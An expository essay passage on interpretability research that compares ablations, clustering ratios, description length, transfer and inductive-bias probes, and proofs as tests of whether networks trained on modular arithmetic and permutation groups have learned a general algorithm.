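Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still be organised very differently inside. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the lazy-training account, argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this matters more than most researchers assume. They studied small networks that each draw one picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers then trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

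The pictures matched, but the networks behaved differently when the researchers changed single weights. In the bred network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture without isolating any particular part of it. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes one thing, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. They expect such a network to be worse at further learning, although testing its current outputs would not reveal this.

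The demonstration proves that networks can produce the same output while being organised differently inside. It is weaker evidence about how common the disorder is. Each network trained by gradient descent learned a single picture, so nothing in training favoured a movable mouth, whereas people had selected the ancestors of the bred networks over many generations. A large model trained on varied data may or may not be more orderly.

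### Removing, swapping and sorting

Ablations and swaps can detect differences that don't show in a network's answers, but both can mislead. An ablation may do damage only because it puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and the reliability of a swap depends on how accurately the researcher has matched parts of the network to parts of the algorithm. Nanda's restricted and excluded loss also require researchers to know the key frequencies.

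A measure that needs no knowledge of the algorithm comes from Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*. It takes the network's internal states just before the output, groups held-out examples by their right answers, and calculates

ILDR = (average squared distance between the centres of two groups) / (average squared distance of an example from its own group's centre).

The ratio is high when all the sums that leave a remainder of 13 are close together and far from those that leave 14. In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, held-out accuracy passed 95 per cent between 500 and 1,300 steps after the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. In a single run on permutations of five objects, the ratio reached that threshold at step 5,400, and the network generalised at step 20,200.

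This ratio helps predict grokking, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm the network has learned. Any network that answers correctly has to separate the answers somewhere before its output, so the ratio is close to a more sensitive measure of accuracy. Even a network that implements a complete lookup table could produce perfect groups.

### Description length

The compression account of understanding suggests measuring how short a description of the network can be. The ideal measure would be Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the network's weights. No program can compute this length in general, but the combined size of any compressed file of the weights and the program that unpacks it gives an upper limit.

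Ordinary file compression gives a poor limit, because most of what the weights contain is random residue from their starting values and from training. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, first make the weights coarser, keeping the result only if

|L(θ, D) − L(θ̂, D)| < ε,

where L is the loss, D the data, θ the original weights, θ̂ the coarser ones and ε the change in loss they are willing to accept. Then they compress θ̂. This produced descriptions 30 to 40 times shorter than simpler methods did. In networks with suitable regularisation, the description grew while the network memorised and shrank as it generalised. Networks without regularisation kept long descriptions and never generalised.

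A description may be long only because the compression program missed a pattern. Small weights don't guarantee a short description, since a network can store detail in fine differences between small numbers. DeMoss and colleagues found that this happens under weight decay, so they add noise to the weights during training, which wipes out differences smaller than the noise. A description can also shrink without any change of algorithm, as when a linear model drops its noise features.

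There is a mathematical reason to expect short descriptions and good generalisation to go together. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the Kolmogorov complexity and n the number of training examples. But the guarantee is rarely of practical use for networks like these. With Nanda's 3,830 training sums, the square root exceeds 1 once the description is longer than about 7,600 bits, and an error rate can't exceed 1 anyway. A network would have to compress to less than a kilobyte before the formula guaranteed anything at all.

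### Learning something new

Transfer tests retrain a network on a related task, such as subtraction after addition, and count the training steps it needs. As Sager's networks showed, a network may learn quickly because it has a reusable circuit or just because it has idle neurons, so a fair test needs a control network with as many idle neurons and no circuit. Slow learning is ambiguous too, because ordinary training may break up a useful circuit before the network can reuse it.

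*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) measures what a model tends to assume when it has very little new data. The method, called an inductive bias probe, starts with a theory of the domain that the model might have learned. Researchers repeatedly fit the model to small artificial datasets consistent with that theory and study its predictions for the remaining cases. If the model has learned the theory's structure, its predictions should follow that structure. For modular addition, researchers could teach a network a new label for the number 13. A network that uses rotations might extend the label to 5 and 21, which sit next to 13 on the circle with frequency 14, while a lookup table wouldn't extend it to any other number.

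The main case in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* is planetary motion. A transformer trained on orbits predicted them well, but when the researchers trained it further on related physics problems, it did not generalize as Newton's laws would require. Held-out accuracy on orbits did not reveal this failure. The probe tests for one theory at a time, so a model that fails may have learned a different theory that predicts equally well. The result may also depend on how the researchers carry out the extra training.

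### Right definitions, wrong applications

Researchers can ask a language model to state a rule as well as apply it, which they can't do with a network that only adds numbers. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out most misunderstandings. For example, someone who can define a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise one. If a model misunderstands concepts in ways that no person would, passing the same exam is much weaker evidence that it understands them.

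In their best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a verse with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers took concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, kept the cases in which a model had defined the concept correctly, and measured how often it then failed to classify, produce or edit examples. Such failures were common in every model they tested. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but the same method can be used to test newer models.

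The test measures separately whether a model can explain a concept and whether it can apply it. People who can do one can normally do the other, so the test is a good check on the assumption that a fluent explanation proves understanding. Its weakness is that a model can misapply a concept for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, rhyme depends on sound, and a model that processes text as pieces of words has only indirect information about sound.

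### Three accounts of group multiplication

Three teams examined networks that combine permutations of five objects, the task that Jeong and colleagues used. The networks had nearly the same design, with a single hidden layer, but the teams explained them differently. This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about all tests of internal mechanisms.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. In their account, the network looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) that a representation ρ assigns to the two permutations, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate answer c the score

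tr[ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)],

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the entries on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, ρ(n) is a 2 × 2 rotation matrix and the score becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues offered the same kind of evidence as Nanda. In their main network, the predicted scores for two representations, even-or-odd and a four-dimensional one called standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the output. Deleting the standard ρ(ab) terms from the neurons raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that comes from giving all 120 answers equal probability. Replacing the neurons with exact entries of the product matrices lowered the loss by 70 per cent. But the ρ(ab) terms made up only 11 per cent of the variance in the relevant neurons, and the researchers did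 not show in detail how neurons that add their inputs and set negative totals to zero could multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from the trivial even-or-odd case. In their account, each neuron helps to rule out certain answers. Think of a permutation as a shuffle of five cards. Suppose the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 1. Together they move a card from place 5 to place 1 exactly when k = m. One of their example neurons gives the five places the values v = 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and computes

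ReLU[v(m) − v(k)].

If k = m, the values cancel and the output is 0. If m = 2 and k = 4, the output is 4, so the combined shuffle can't send place 5 to place 1. If m = 4 and k = 2, the difference is −4 and the neuron outputs 0, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect that case. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing which pairs are ruled out identifies the shuffle.

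The shuffles that take one given place to another form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). More than 99 per cent of the neurons in 228 networks, trained on shuffles of five or six objects, showed at least some tendency to take constant values on cosets. Deleting the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on five objects. Stander and colleagues also made changes that should help or harm the networks if their account is right. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs did no harm. Replacing the cut-off with the absolute value, which lets one neuron cover both signs, reduced the loss to almost nothing. They concluded that Chughtai's algorithm was wrong. They also noted that it could not be equivalent to theirs, since the group of shuffles of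 five objects has 156 subgroups and only seven irreducible representations.

Both explanations had passed ablations, and the second had also passed further experiments designed to test it. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. In four dimensions, five points can all be the same distance apart, as the four corners of a regular tetrahedron are in three. The matrices of the standard representation rearrange these five points as the shuffles rearrange cards. Each neuron projects the points onto a line, which gives every point a number, and those numbers are the place values v in Stander's account. The neuron's weights are therefore both built from entries of Chughtai's matrices and constant on Stander's cosets, so the two teams had described different properties of the same weights.

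The new account also says how the neurons work together. With x and y as the inputs and z as a candidate answer, one circuit computes

score(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ × ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′],

where the sum runs over all pairs of points b and b′, and a is the direction of the line. The circuit needs neurons for every pair of points, and they must all use the same line. If they do, the right answer leads by the same amount whatever the inputs are. This also solves a puzzle from Chughtai's experiments, where networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The standard one needs five points and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and at least 100. That may be why all of Jeong's networks chose the same one.

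### Explanations as proofs

Another plausible story would not have settled much, so Wu and colleagues turned explanations into proofs. Their program takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation, and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network, M, and a limit on how much the real network's scores could reduce that lead for each pair of inputs, E(x, y). The real network must get a pair right if

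M > E(x, y).

The network's accuracy is at least the share of pairs that meet this condition. A false explanation can't inflate this minimum, because it produces an idealised network unlike the real one, which makes E large.

This network is small enough to check by running all 14,400 pairs, which took 2.2 seconds on average. The proof took 0.75 seconds, not counting the time needed to find the explanation. It is faster because the idealised network has the same lead for every pair, so one check covers them all. The proof is useful mainly as a test of the explanation, because it gives a good guarantee only if the explanation captures nearly everything that affects the answers.

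Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and tested them on every pair of inputs, and the average accuracy was 100 per cent. The coset explanation guaranteed no accuracy for any of the networks. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 networks and close to zero for about half. Many of the failures had a visible cause. In 45 networks, either the neurons of a circuit used different lines or some pairs of points had no neurons. The networks with differing lines were just as accurate but tended to have higher loss and larger weights. They are a small, measured example of the disorder that Akarsh Kumar's team describes.

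A guarantee of zero doesn't refute an explanation, because the program has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves open. The coset account was silent about several such things, including how the neurons' output weights vary. Better evidence that Stander's experiments were weak came from repeating them on networks that add modulo 53. That group has no subgroups apart from itself and the one containing only zero, so a coset algorithm is impossible there. The results went the same way:

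| Change to the network | Accuracy, permutations of five objects (Stander) | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 (Wu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse one sign | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Absolute value instead of cut-off | 100% | 99.88% |

The experiments would have come out this way for several different algorithms, so passing them was only weak support for one.

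The dispute is partly settled. Both early teams described individual neurons correctly, since every network Wu and colleagues examined had both properties, but these properties do not explain the whole computation, as the teams had thought. The full mechanism is still unknown for roughly half the networks. That share can be higher for other mathematical groups, and the new explanation visibly failed for 78 per cent of networks trained on the even permutations of five objects.

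Later theory supports the description of single neurons. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, prove that in a simplified network with squaring neurons, each neuron almost certainly settles on one representation (together with its mirror image, if the two differ). Its weights also take the simple, aligned form that Wu's team had observed. But their network trains on the complete table, so it has no unseen cases and can't grok. They also work out how the neurons combine to give right answers only for groups in which order doesn't matter.

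### Whose understanding?

In this field, "understanding" often means the researcher's understanding of the network. Barez and colleagues use the word this way when they ask whether understanding how models work makes those models safer, and so do Wu and colleagues when they say they understand about half of their networks. Whether a network understands its task is a separate question. On most accounts, a printed table of sums understands nothing, even though we understand it completely. The networks that Wu's team couldn't explain combine permutations as accurately as the ones they could.

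Researchers switch from one sense to the other most easily when they describe results. Stander and colleagues write that "the models discover the true subgroup structure of the full group". They found that neurons take constant values on cosets, and they searched through all 156 subgroups themselves to find the matching one. Nothing in the network needs to represent the fact that a set of permutations is a subgroup.

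Kvinge and colleagues similarly trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a network's internal states, to tell whether both inputs belonged to a particular subgroup. It usually did better than a probe for a random set of the same size, which they count as evidence that the network had captured the subgroup. But the network may never use the information the probe extracts. In transformers trained on permutations of five objects, the probe could detect the subgroup of even permutations in those that took more than 100 epochs to learn the task, but not in those that learned it within 50. They suggest that grokking may produce cleaner solutions that contain more of the group's structure. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and Manning-Coe's matched networks learned much the same features with and without a delay.

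A proof of accuracy doesn't connect the two senses of understanding either. It shows that the researchers' description is good enough to predict the network's answers, and researchers could write an equally rigorous proof for a pocket calculator.

### Three systems on the same tests

The table below applies the tests to a complete lookup table for addition modulo 113, to Levi's delayed linear regression after it has generalised, and to a network that adds by rotation. "Measured" means researchers ran the test on such a system, and "inferred" means the result follows from how the system works or from tests on similar ones. Most cells are inferred, including every result for swapping. The linear model does at least as well as the rotation network on nearly every test, although it never changed its algorithm and hardly anyone would say it understands anything.

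| Test | Complete lookup table | Delayed linear regression | Rotation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples | All correct (inferred) | Nearly all correct after the delay (measured) | Nearly all correct (measured) |
| Inputs unlike the training set | Fails, having no row for them (inferred) | Passes, since the same coefficients apply (inferred) | Fails on numbers absent from training (inferred) |
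| Removing a part | Spoils one answer per row (inferred) | Spoils most answers (inferred) | Removing the key frequencies spoils most answers (measured) |
| Swapping a part between two inputs | Gives one of two stored answers, or a tie (inferred) | Gives the predicted new sum (inferred) | Gives the answer that the mixed angles predict (inferred) |
| Description length | About 87,000 bits (inferred) | One coefficient per input, however many examples (inferred) | Shrinks as the network generalises (measured in modular arithmetic) |
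| Transfer to a related task | No head start (inferred) | Head start if the new coefficients are similar (inferred) | Little, apart from the benefit of idle neurons (measured) |
| Assumptions when learning something new | None (inferred) | The answer is a weighted sum (inferred) | Neighbours on a circle are alike (inferred) |
| Defining a concept and applying it | Can't be run | Can't be run | Can't be run |
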